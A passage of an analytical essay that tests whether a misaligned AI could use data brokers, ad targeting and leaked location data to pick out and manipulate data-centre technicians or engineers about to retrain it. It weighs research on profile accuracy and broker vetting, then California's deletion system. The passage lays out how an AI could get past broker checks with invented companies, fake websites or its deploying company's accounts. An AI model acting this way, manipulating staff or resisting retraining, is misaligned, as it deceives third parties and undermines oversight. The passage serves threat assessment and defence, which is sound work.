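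Advertisers can also use advertisements to track people. In 2017 Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno tested what an ordinary customer could learn from reports of where advertisements had appeared. They bought advertisements through a demand-side platform and aimed them at 10 real users and 10 simulated ones, according to the University of Washington's *Security Lab researchers uncover how online advertising can be used to track individuals* (2017). For roughly $1,000, by the university's estimate, a buyer could locate a phone to within about 8 metres, find out within 10 minutes that it had arrived at a chosen place, and see which apps its owner used, even if the owner never clicked on anything.

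*ADINT*, the University of Washington team's own summary, explains that the method had limits. The buyer first had to learn the phone's advertising ID, and the phone's owner had to use apps with advertisements and stay in one place for about five minutes. Even so, a method like this could have revealed the shifts missing from the technician's file in the earlier example.

Some of these openings have since closed or narrowed. LinkedIn dismissed the researchers' report in April 2023, but by November it had fixed the fault and their campaigns no longer worked. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before reading the advertising ID, which hinders the kind of tracking that Vines and his colleagues tested. The 2022 version of OpenRTB marked year of birth and gender as fields that exchanges should stop using.

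Facebook's record shows why a platform's stated limits shouldn't be taken on trust. After the 2010 study, the company reportedly blocked campaigns with audiences of fewer than 20 people, yet ten years later it delivered nine campaigns to audiences of one. Its software flagged the audience as too narrow in only one of the 21 cases, and after a small change that campaign still reached only its target. Facebook closed the researchers' account a few days after the experiment without saying why. The experiment may not have been the reason, because the researchers had also used the account for other work that queried Facebook's systems heavily.

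González-Cabañas and colleagues recommended that Facebook refuse any campaign with fewer than 1,000 active users in its audience. This would stop an advertiser from targeting one person alone, but showing the ad to 1,000 people to reach that person would add little to the cost. One of their broader campaigns cost €28.74 for 4,883 views, or about €6 per thousand. However, the message would have to make sense to the other 999 people, and any of them could report it.

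## What makes a profile psychological, and how accurate profiles are

Precise targeting is of little use to an AI if the profile behind it is wrong or covers the wrong things. The argument's first premise is that commercial systems hold information that predicts what influences particular people. "Profile" can refer to four kinds of information, and most of them fall some way short of predicting that.

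A recorded fact is something somebody noted when it happened, such as the Ohio man's purchase of a tent. A predicted purchase is a guess about what someone will buy or respond to, such as a score for student-loan offers. A personality trait is a lasting tendency, such as being outgoing or anxious. Susceptibility to an appeal is how much a particular message would change what a particular person does. The technician's dread of blame makes him susceptible to a story about a reprimand, while a colleague might ignore the same story. Strictly, the premise is about susceptibility, and the other kinds of information are only clues to it.

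Brokers sell recorded facts and predicted purchases in bulk, and advertising platforms let customers target people using both. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports that age and gender are the most popular data among advertisers. The evidence on predicting personality from data comes mainly from academics, who give volunteers a questionnaire and then try to predict their scores. Some commercial labels sound psychological, such as a segment The Markup found on Xandr for people prone to depression. But a broker can assign such a label based on someone's shopping, without measuring any psychological trait.

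Researchers have also tried to measure susceptibility. In one of the surveys in *Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook*, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to "like" a topic that their friends had liked, then filled in a questionnaire about how easily others influence them. Both measures are self-reported, and a tendency to follow friends is very different from a fear of blame. Measuring one person's susceptibility directly is harder still, because nobody can observe both how the technician acts after hearing the story about the reprimand and how he would have acted without hearing it.

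### Personality from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known evidence that software can infer personality from ordinary behaviour. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the clicks that show approval of a page, a product or a friend's post. Most had also taken a 20-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability).

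The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 broader patterns of liking, then fitted a formula to predict each test score from those patterns. They tested the formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

They reported the results as correlations, where 0 means predictions and test scores are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. Some useful clues had no obvious link to what they predicted. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Further Likes improved the predictions, but each added less than the one before.

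Kosinski and colleagues also reported that the software could tell gay men from straight men in 88 per cent of cases. This means that if someone picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the software would give the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the software classified 88 per cent of men correctly. Only about 4 per cent of the men in the sample were gay, so a program that called every man straight would have classified about 96 per cent of them correctly without identifying any of the gay men.

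Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared how well software and people's friends judge personality. It used 86,220 volunteers and a longer test of 100 questions. The software's predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, while their Facebook friends' judgements correlated at 0.49.

Later reviews found software less accurate than the 2015 study did. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 42 studies of computer prediction and found a correlation of 0.30. For human judges, it found correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. These figures come from separate sets of studies, so they don't compare computers and humans directly, as the 2015 study did. But that study's 0.49 for friends is within the usual human range, while its 0.56 for software is well above the average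 for computers. Other reviews of social media data had found similar or slightly higher figures for computers. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Marengo and Settanni, 2018) reported correlations from 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining* found an average of 0.33 and concluded that the data did not yet allow predictions about individuals.

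The most recent review is the least favourable. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, examined 41 studies and concluded that digital records can predict only about 5 per cent of the variation in personality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study's methods were, and much less on the type of model or data. For instance, a model tested on the same people it was trained on will appear more accurate than it is.

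Language models can draw on messier material, such as photos and calendars. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had a language model make inferences about 465 people from data on their phones. The people rated 48.8 per cent of the inferences accurate and another 16.7 per cent somewhat accurate. Many of the inferences were about where people lived or what they earned, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a model can infer personality.

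### What a correlation says about one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a prediction accounts for. *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains that a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16 per cent.

Accuracy may be easier to understand as the size of a typical error. Suppose a personality test is scored like an IQ test, with an average of 100 and about two-thirds of people within 15 points of it. Someone who knows nothing about the technician should guess 100, and will typically be wrong by about 15 points. The table shows how much a prediction from digital data reduces that error, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

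| Source of the guess | Correlation | Typical error, in points | How often it correctly places someone above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 15.0 | 50% |
| Digital records, 2026 review | 0.22 | 14.6 | 57% |
| Digital data, 2024 review | 0.30 | 14.3 | 60% |
| Openness from Likes, 2013 | 0.43 | 13.5 | 64% |
| Personality from Likes, 2015 | 0.56 | 12.4 | 69% |

The table slightly understates the software's accuracy, because some of the error comes from the test. When people in the 2013 study took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. If all of that disagreement were noise in the test, the correlation between the software's predictions and people's true openness would be about 0.6, and the software would place people on the correct side of average about 71 per cent of the time. That is useful, but the software would still misplace more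 than a quarter of people.

A manipulator also has to infer from a trait which appeal will work. Suppose anxiety has a correlation of 0.4 with dread of blame, and software's predictions of anxiety have a correlation of 0.4 with actual anxiety. If the predictions are informative about dread of blame only through anxiety, their correlation with that dread is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The software would then correctly judge whether the technician dreads blame more than average about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance advertisements could stress security to anxious people and threats to calmer ones, but their study tested only how well traits could be predicted.

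### Audits of commercial segments

The claims behind commercial segments are usually simpler than those behind personality scores, and outsiders can check some of them. In the first of three field tests in 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms could choose which data to buy and where to show the advertisement. In the other two tests, the researchers compared brokers' labels for people's browsers with what those people had said about themselves in surveys.

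| Group the buyer wanted | Share of the people reached or labelled who belonged to it | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, through ad-buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% |
| Men aged 25–54, from brokers' labels alone | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| People aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| People aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| People aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
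| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The second column can only be interpreted alongside the third. The sports segment was right 87 per cent of the time, but two-thirds of people like sport, and the researchers counted anyone who played, watched or wanted to read about it as interested. The segment for people aged 35 to 44 was right only 32 per cent of the time, but that was a bigger improvement on chance.

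The result for men is strange, because even random labels should have been right about half the time. Shared devices may be part of the reason, since the "male" label was right for 37 per cent of people in households with children and 51 per cent in households without. More women than men may also have taken part in the surveys, in which case random "male" labels would have been right less than half the time.

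The ad-buying platforms did much better than the labels alone, but their accuracy ranged from 40 to 72 per cent. They could choose websites that men visit, so the improvement may have come partly from where they placed the advertisement.

These tests relied on browser cookies and are ten years old. Newer evidence is patchy. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, note that advertising platforms publish no estimates of how accurate their demographic labels are, and that outside audits have produced conflicting results. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher requested their own data from brokers, and 22 supplied some. One sent details of car-insurance policies, including policy numbers, dates and listed drivers. The inferences were much vaguer. Four brokers sent guesses that included several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two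 wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. This is one person's experience, but it fits the errors that volunteers found in their Acxiom files.

### Whom brokers profile worst

A profile's accuracy depends heavily on who the person is. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (2022), Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński sent Experian the names and addresses of 35,720 North Carolina voters and bought their ages. Experian's answer was within one year of the age in the voter records for 64 per cent of white voters and 51 per cent of Hispanic voters. For most of the rest, it either found no match or gave a wrong age marked as exact. It also did worse with younger people and people in poorer areas.

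In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across 15 brokers. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate, apparently because they own more devices and spend more time online. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Tucker told a seminar that paying more didn't improve accuracy either (Klein, *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*).

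This pattern slightly favours a misaligned AI. The people who run data centres and train AI models tend to be well paid and own plenty of devices, so commercial data about them is probably more accurate than average. But an AI couldn't get more accurate profiles just by choosing an expensive broker.

### One thousand technicians

Even a fairly good segment can be wrong about most of the people in it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 technicians strongly dread blame, and a broker sells a segment meant to identify them. The segment includes 70 of the 100, a hit rate of 70 per cent. It also includes 180 of the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Of the 250 people in the segment, only 70, or 28 per cent, strongly dread blame.

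The broker could truthfully advertise that its segment finds 70 per cent of the technicians who dread blame. A careless buyer might take this to mean that 70 per cent of the people in the segment dread blame. That share is actually much lower, because technicians without the trait outnumber those with it by nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 technicians had the trait, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce a segment of 205 people, only 7 of whom would have it.

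This imaginary segment assumes that brokers are more accurate than they may be in practice. A buyer using it is 2.8 times as likely to find the right person as one picking at random, whereas the ad-buying platforms in the 2016 test averaged 2.2 times. The brokers' labels for people aged 18 to 24, who were also about 10 per cent of the population, were barely more accurate than chance. A segment of 250 people with that accuracy would contain about 27 who belonged in it, compared with 25 in a random group of the same size.

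An AI could try to improve its accuracy by combining segments. If a second broker's segment had the same error rates but independent errors, both segments would include 49 of the technicians who dread blame and 36 of those who don't, so 58 per cent of the people in both would have the trait. A third such segment would raise the figure to 83 per cent. But brokers that share suppliers also share mistakes, and if the second broker had copied its segment from the first, combining the two would add no information.

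### Are the profiles mostly noise?

A sceptic could reasonably say that most of this information is noise. Brokers' labels for men were less accurate than a coin toss, and the most recent review found that digital records explain about a twentieth of the variation in personality. Kaplan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which at least 40 per cent of brokers' facts about people were wrong or out of date, although that research relied on about 200 volunteers who may not have been typical. The evidence is against the first premise if it requires an accurate psychological profile of a named person.

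As with the student-loan letters, an advertiser who reaches many people can still profit from weak information if the price is low enough. Neumann and colleagues estimate that a thousand banner advertisements cost $1.67 without targeting, and that about 265 of them would reach men aged 25 to 54. With targeting, the thousand cost $4.20 and about 590 would reach these men. Reaching a thousand of them would therefore cost $6.30 without targeting and $7.12 with it, so the advertiser would do better not to buy the data. Video advertisements are more expensive to show, and targeting would cut the cost of reaching a thousand of these men by video from about $45 to $32.

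A misaligned AI would be more like the video advertiser. Each approach would be risky because the technician might report it, so even a crude way of choosing whom to approach could be useful. But if a single report would end the plan, the AI would still face a high risk of failure. Choosing someone from the imaginary segment would reduce the chance of starting with the wrong technician from 90 per cent to 72 per cent.

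The information is least useful when the AI can't choose its target. If twelve particular engineers are about to retrain it, the AI has to deal with those twelve, and a wrong detail could make them suspicious. It could check a recorded fact, such as a former employer, against an engineer's LinkedIn page before using it, but it couldn't check an anxiety score that way.

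## How openly personal data is sold

Weak profiles can still help an AI choose whom to approach, but only if it has access to them. The argument's second premise is that an AI agent could obtain commercial data or use it without seeing it. Advertising platforms let customers use profiles they never see. To get the data itself, an AI would have to find a company willing to provide it. Sellers differ in what data they provide and what they ask buyers before providing it.

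### What the buyer ends up with

Besides lists of named people, segments and lookups, some brokers sell the movements of individual phones.

This location data usually comes without names. Ingo Dachwitz, a journalist at the German news site netzpolitik.org, said in a talk covered in Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026) that each row in the files brokers gave his team had a date and time, an advertising ID, the phone's operating system, and a latitude and longitude. The advertising ID lets a buyer join the rows for one phone into a trail. The trail often reveals where the owner lives and works, and a telephone directory or social media profile may then supply the name.

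People-search profiles sold online can cover people in sensitive jobs. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) mention that one of them had earlier found profiles for sale that appeared to give the home addresses and family details of senior American military figures.

| Product | What the buyer ends up holding | What an AI could use it for | What the AI would still lack |
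|---|---|---|---|
| Named records | A file of names, contact details and chosen facts | Finding many possible helpers and contacting them | Any assurance that the facts are right |
| Device-level location | A trail of places and times for each phone | Learning which phones are regularly at a building, and when | The owners' names and contact details |
| Segment | The ability to advertise to a group | Reaching many people with one message | The identities of the people in the group |
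| Paid lookup | An address, relatives and similar facts about one person | Preparing to contact someone it can't avoid dealing with | Anything that public records and brokers' files leave out |

Some brokers combine these products. One location broker told the researchers that it could add habits and interests to a customer's list of named people by inferring them from those people's movements, though it would not share the movement data itself. The broker called its location data anonymous, but this service would require a way of matching phones to names.

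### Buying lists of soldiers

Sherman and colleagues at Duke University studied what data about American soldiers a hostile government could buy. They first searched the websites of 533 data brokers and found the words "military" and "veteran" more than 6,700 times each. The products for sale included a list called "Hard Core Military Families".

The team then contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three of them. It first used an ordinary US email address, then repeated the orders from an address ending in .asia to see whether the brokers treated foreign buyers differently. The team numbered the brokers in its study instead of naming them.

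| Seller | Sold to the US address | Sold to the .asia address |
|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | Contact details of 5,000 service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives (20 cents each); health conditions of 15,000 service members (about 22 cents) | Contact details of 5,000 service members and veterans (32 cents) |
| Broker 4 | Contact details of 5,000 service members (12.5 cents) | Contact details of 5,000 service members and veterans, with age, home value, and interest in charity, politics and casinos (12 cents) |
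| Broker 6 | Contact details of 4,951 service members, with politics, income, net worth, credit rating and religion (about 21 cents) | Contact details of 5,048 service members and veterans, with children's ages, ethnicity, religion and credit rating (25 cents) |

Altogether the team bought nearly 50,000 records, all with names, for a little over $10,000. One of Broker 3's lists also included each person's agency and field of work, such as IT. A similar list for private companies would help an AI look for data-centre technicians, but the researchers did not try to buy one.

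Brokers price these lists for bulk buyers. Broker 6 charged $500 for basic details of 2,500 people (20 cents each) and $15,000 for 1.5 million people (one cent each). Another broker had a minimum order of $1,000. Bulk lists suit an AI that can choose among many possible helpers. An AI that had to influence twelve particular engineers would do better to look them up individually, because it could buy thousands of records and still not find them.

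The lists were easy to buy, but a list's contents may not match its label. In the list that Broker 6 sold to the US address, 51 per cent of the people were women and 72 per cent were Republicans. The researchers cite figures showing that about 17 per cent of American service members are women and 34 per cent identify as Republican. Broker 6's second list left religion blank for 52 per cent of people and sometimes gave conflicting numbers of children for the same person. Broker 3 promised that at least 90 per cent of its data would be accurate, but it seemed to verify only the email addresses.

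### What the brokers asked

Five of the 12 brokers had no check beyond asking for payment details. Six required a phone call before a sale, and another said it dealt only with "verified companies".

The three brokers that sold data did little to vet the team. Broker 3 asked to see a sample of the material the team would send to people on the list, but dropped the request when the team said it would not contact anyone. Broker 4 wanted to verify the buyer's identity by phone, then offered to skip this if the team paid by bank transfer instead of credit card. Broker 6 asked only for the details on the purchase order. Sherman and colleagues suspected that some brokers' checks were meant more to ensure payment than to identify the customer.

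Five other brokers turned the team down, stopped replying or would not supply what it wanted:

- Broker 1 stopped responding after the team accidentally used a card that had been flagged for unrelated fraud.
- Broker 2 was the one that dealt only with verified companies.
- Broker 5 held a call and then objected that the team had no website and no "legitimate organizational entity". It also wanted a sample mailing.
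- Broker 8, which sold location data, seemed open to tracking military personnel during a call but then went silent.
- Broker 9 would not sell location data around military bases, schools, hospitals or abortion clinics.

The team chose not to pursue the remaining four, mostly because their data looked similar to what others sold. Two of these wanted a non-disclosure agreement before describing their data in detail, and one wanted a US tax form.

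The .asia address made little difference. Broker 3 offered fewer kinds of data than before, though the researchers couldn't tell whether a policy or a different salesperson explained this. Broker 4 complained that it could not vet the company. It withheld income and credit data but sold the rest, and later suggested that the researchers buy 100,000 records at once. Broker 6 again asked no questions, and its list included people with addresses at Fort Bragg and Quantico, two large military sites.

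The study is good evidence that some brokers ask strangers very little, but weaker evidence that they would sell to a buyer without an institution or bank account. The team gave Duke's postal address on its invoices, and its bank transfers were marked as coming from the university, so a broker that looked at the payment would have seen a respectable American institution. The study also predates newer US rules on selling personal data to certain foreign buyers, so some of these brokers may be more careful now.

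### Free samples of people's movements

The Duke team asked about location data but did not buy any. In 2024 a broker gave journalists at netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk 3.6 billion location points from 11 million phones in Germany, covering two months, according to the German parliamentary paper *Drucksache 21/2855* (2025). The file was a free preview of a monthly subscription priced at around $14,000. Some of its device IDs and timestamps were wrong, so the true number of phones was probably lower.

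The reporters found the broker through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that connects buyers with sellers but doesn't handle the data itself. A follow-up listed in *Schlagwort*, netzpolitik.org's index to the investigation, reported that Datarade was still providing a platform for the trade a year later.

The journalists and their partners in other countries then looked at people who work for the European Union. Their free samples included 278 million location points from Belgium, according to netzpolitik.org's *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (2025). They found about 2,000 points from 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, and 9,600 points from 543 devices at NATO's headquarters. They worked out the home addresses of five current or former EU employees, three of them in senior positions. The newest file dated from July 2025, according to heise online's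 *Espionage via Online Gray Market*.

A small sample of personal data can be enough to find somebody. Nicolas Baudoux, a reporter at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*, used a sample covering only two weeks to find out where a colleague had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

This data would be useful to an AI mainly because it can be searched by building instead of by name. Someone who wanted to know who worked at a data centre could look for phones that were there most days. The location trails would also show roughly when each person came and went. But a free sample covers only the places and weeks the broker chooses, and it may not include the right person's phone.

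Dachwitz said that the brokers must have known they were dealing with journalists. The reporters were real people with traceable employers, so their success doesn't prove that an unknown buyer would get the same files. But a broker that thought carefully about its customers would have had good reason to avoid journalists, who might expose it.

Other companies sell access to a tracking tool instead of a file. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reported that US Customs and Border Protection had used location data from the advertising industry to track phones, and that the immigration agency ICE had bought access to similar tools. These sales are poor evidence of how such companies would treat a stranger, because a seller knows who it is dealing with when the customer is a government agency.

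### Data that escapes without a sale

Checking who buys data does not prevent it from being stolen. According to *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025), hackers announced in early January 2025 that they had broken into Gravy Analytics, an American location data broker. They threatened to publish all its location data unless it paid a ransom by 24 January, and posted some files as proof.

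In a notice about the breach, Gravy Analytics (2025) confirmed that someone had obtained files that could contain personal data. It said any such data probably concerned users of services run by other companies, which had supplied the data to Gravy. Many of the people affected would therefore have had no reason to know that Gravy held data about them.

An independent researcher examined a fragment of the stolen data and found about 30 million records, mostly from the first days of January 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers*. The hacker claimed to have 10 terabytes in total. If that claim is true and the rest resembles the fragment, the full set would contain more than 200 billion records.

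An AI that found a leaked file like this would not have to pay or explain itself to anyone. But it couldn't choose which people or dates the file covered, and the data would get older. A home address from January 2025 might still be right two years later, while a pattern of night shifts could change within weeks. An AI that could break into a broker's systems would have more choice and fresher data.

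### Which checks would stop an AI

None of these investigations tested an AI as the buyer. But the questions the brokers asked give some idea of how well an AI would do if it could write fluent emails and speak convincingly on a call.

| What the broker wants | Example from the Duke study | Would it stop such an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for buying, or a sample mailing | Broker 3 asked for a sample mailing | No, because the AI could write one |
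| A website | Broker 5 objected that the team had none | No, because the AI could build one |
| A phone call | Six brokers required one | Probably not, if the caller only has to sound like a customer |
| A tax form or non-disclosure agreement | Broker 7 wanted a tax form, and Brokers 10 and 11 wanted agreements | Only if the broker checks the details |
| A registered company | Broker 2 sold only to verified companies | Yes, unless the AI controls a company or works for one |
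| Payment | All three sellers | Yes, unless the AI can use someone's card or account |
| Limits on what it sells | Broker 9 would not sell locations around military bases | Yes, for that data, whoever is asking |

Most of the checks in the upper part of the table test whether a buyer can behave like a business. They may once have deterred casual fraudsters, because writing a plausible mailing and building a website took some effort, but an AI could do both with very little effort.

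It is harder to judge whether paperwork would stop an AI. To draw up its agreement, Broker 11 asked for the organisation's legal name, state of incorporation and billing address, and the name of the person who would sign. An AI could invent all of these. The deception would fail if the broker looked up the company in a public register and phoned a number listed there, but would probably succeed if the broker just filed the form.

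A buyer turned away by a careful broker can also try others. Three of the 12 brokers sold the Duke team what it wanted. If every broker had the same one-in-four chance of selling to a stranger, independently of the others, a buyer who tried eight of them would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one seller. The chance may be higher for a buyer like the Duke team, since the team gave up on four brokers that might have sold to it, but it could be much lower for an AI without a bank account.

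The easiest buyer for an AI to impersonate would be the company using it. If a marketing company used an AI agent to order mailing lists, the agent would already have a registered company behind it, a way to pay, and perhaps an account the broker had approved years earlier. An order for a list of IT workers near a certain data centre might not surprise the broker. The person most likely to question the order would be an employee of the marketing company who knew that no client had asked for the list.

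## Laws that limit the sale of personal data

Suppose a marketing company in Ohio has always obeyed the law, and its AI agent orders a list of IT workers without anyone there knowing. Whether the law would stop the order depends on what the law regulates.

| What the law regulates | Example | What the broker has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The data | California's deletion system | Whether anyone on the list has asked for deletion |
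| The seller | Federal orders against particular location brokers | Whether it is under such an order |
| The buyer | US rules on sales to foreign adversaries | Whether the customer has ties to certain countries |
| The use | The Fair Credit Reporting Act | What the customer plans to do with the data |

The Ohio company would pass any check on the buyer, and its agent could lie about how it would use the data. A deletion request is harder to get around, because it removes a person's record no matter who wants to buy it.

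### California's deletion system

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to register with the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy. It also created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), a website where Californians can use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data. DROP opened on 1 January 2026, and since 1 August brokers have had to collect and process requests at least every 45 days.

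CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP hashes the phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers a person enters, and each broker hashes its own records in the same way to look for matches. If a broker finds a match, it must delete all non-exempt data it holds about that person, and must do so again if it later reacquires the data. If an identifier matches several people, as a shared home phone number might, the broker can keep the data but can't sell it.

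Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported in late November that more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP, with an average of over 200 deletions each. These users make up about 1.7 per cent of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet. If IT workers signed up at the same rate and every request worked, a list of 5,000 of them would lose about 86 names, which would make almost no difference to an AI that could choose among many possible helpers.

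DROP could do more for the twelve engineers who are about to retrain an AI, if they live in California. Signing up takes less than ten minutes, so their employer could reasonably ask all of them to do it. Brokers would then have less data about them to sell, including to a company whose agent was acting on its own. But brokers can keep public records, and DROP doesn't cover data that a company collected directly from its users, so LinkedIn would still have the engineers' profiles and advertisers could still use them.

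A new California law will narrow one of these gaps. From January 2027, Californians who ask a business to delete their data can also make it delete data about them that it obtained from other companies, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). They will still have to ask each business separately, because DROP covers only data brokers. The man in Ohio who bought the tent can't use DROP because it is only for California residents.

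### Why deletion can miss a phone's movements

A broker can delete a record only if it can match the record to a request. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported which identifiers people had submitted by late February, when DROP had about 242,000 users.

| Identifier | Share of requests that included it |
|---|---|
| Phone number | 94% |
| Email address | 91% |
| Vehicle identification number | 24% |
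| Mobile advertising ID | 10% |
| Connected TV ID | 3% |

A company that sells mailing lists probably has a phone number or email address for most people on them, but one that sells location data may have only advertising IDs. It would then be unable to match nine in ten requests to its records, and could truthfully report "record not found" while holding months of the requester's location data.

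The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association, made a similar point to the regulator in its *Preliminary Comment* (2026). Its members mostly hold device and cookie identifiers, and it said some members would match no requests. The association was arguing for lighter audits of such companies, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but CalPrivacy's own figures support its claim.

*Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) reports that by mid-July a third of requests included at least one phone, vehicle or TV identifier. Vehicle numbers may account for most of these. Leaving out an advertising ID doesn't always make a request less effective, because some phones automatically disable tracking through it, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). But many people whose phones still have a working ID probably don't know where to find it.

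### Do brokers comply?

The deletion figures come from the brokers themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that a broker can accurately report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data and backup copies. The Delete Act requires independent audits, but they don't start until 2028.

Brokers' behaviour before DROP gives some reason for doubt. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether brokers published the figures on privacy requests that the Delete Act requires. The researchers checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025 and again 45 days after the 1 July deadline. The share that had published all the required figures rose from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent. A broker failed if it left out a single required category of request, but 45 per cent had published no figures at all.

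The researchers then examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests. They chose brokers that had reported different numbers of requests, including none, and weighted the results to represent all 522. They estimated that 43 per cent of brokers gave people no way to exercise at least one of their privacy rights, although 88 per cent accepted deletion requests. An estimated 37 per cent, including some of the same companies, demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. Users of one opt-out form had to solve eight CAPTCHAs in a row.

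The audit measured published figures and web forms, so it can't show how many brokers deleted data when people asked them to. Brokers that published figures said they had fulfilled more than 80 per cent of most types of request. Brokers in general had little incentive to publish, because the law sets no fine for failing to. They may take deletion more seriously, because the fine for failing to delete data on time is $200 a day.

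Two other studies sent requests to brokers. In one, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, a researcher requested their own data from brokers in late 2024, and more than 40 per cent didn't answer, including two of the three major credit bureaus. One broker asked for cookie values from a website that was down, and didn't reply when the researcher pointed this out.

The 40 per cent figure may be too high. California had 543 registered brokers at the time, but *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that only 454 received a request. If the figure counts the other 89 as silent, the share of contacted brokers that failed to answer could be as low as 28 per cent. A later test in the same paper sent opt-out requests to 358 brokers and deletion requests to 322, all in the names of invented people. Response rates were even lower, perhaps because brokers treated a web form's confirmation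 page as their reply. Invented people have no real records to delete, so this test is better evidence of how brokers respond than of whether they delete data.

DROP removes many of these obstacles, because people no longer have to use each broker's form. It also makes ignoring deletion requests more expensive. The fine is $200 per unprocessed request per day, according to the law firm Fenwick, so a broker with 600,000 overdue requests could in theory owe $120 million a day.

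Fines for failing to register have been far smaller. CalPrivacy fined Rickenbacher Data, a Texas company, $45,000. Rickenbacher had contact details for more than 435,000 people it classified as having Alzheimer's disease. Such a list would be valuable to anyone looking for people who are easy to deceive. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker that registered late. DROP can't send requests to companies that never register. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of brokers registered in one state but not in others.

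Registered brokers must also disclose whether they have shared data with governments, law enforcement, foreign actors or developers of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). The Ohio company is none of these, so the agent's order would not appear in those disclosures.

### Federal rules on foreign buyers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and Congress has concentrated on keeping data from foreign governments. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise location, health information and whether someone serves in the armed forces. A sale like those the Duke team arranged would be illegal if the buyer were a Chinese company.

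The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries, bringing it to six (National Law Review, *The DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Rule*, 2025). The rule has been fully in effect since 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). It covers sales of location data from more than 1,000 devices, basic identifiers for more than 100,000 people, and some data about government employees and sites in any amount. A broker selling covered data to any other foreign customer must have the customer agree by contract not to pass it on to the six countries.

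The rule also requires companies to carry out due diligence and audits for "restricted" transactions, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal updates. These are mainly deals with suppliers, employees and investors who have ties to the six countries. These duties don't cover ordinary sales of data to American customers, but a broker still needs to know who its customers are to avoid an illegal sale. Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force* reports that Unacast, a location data company, began screening customers more closely in response to the rule.

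This screening could stop an AI that had no company behind it, but not the agent in Ohio. The broker would check the marketing company, correctly conclude that it was American, and sell the list.

### Orders against sellers and an abandoned rule on use

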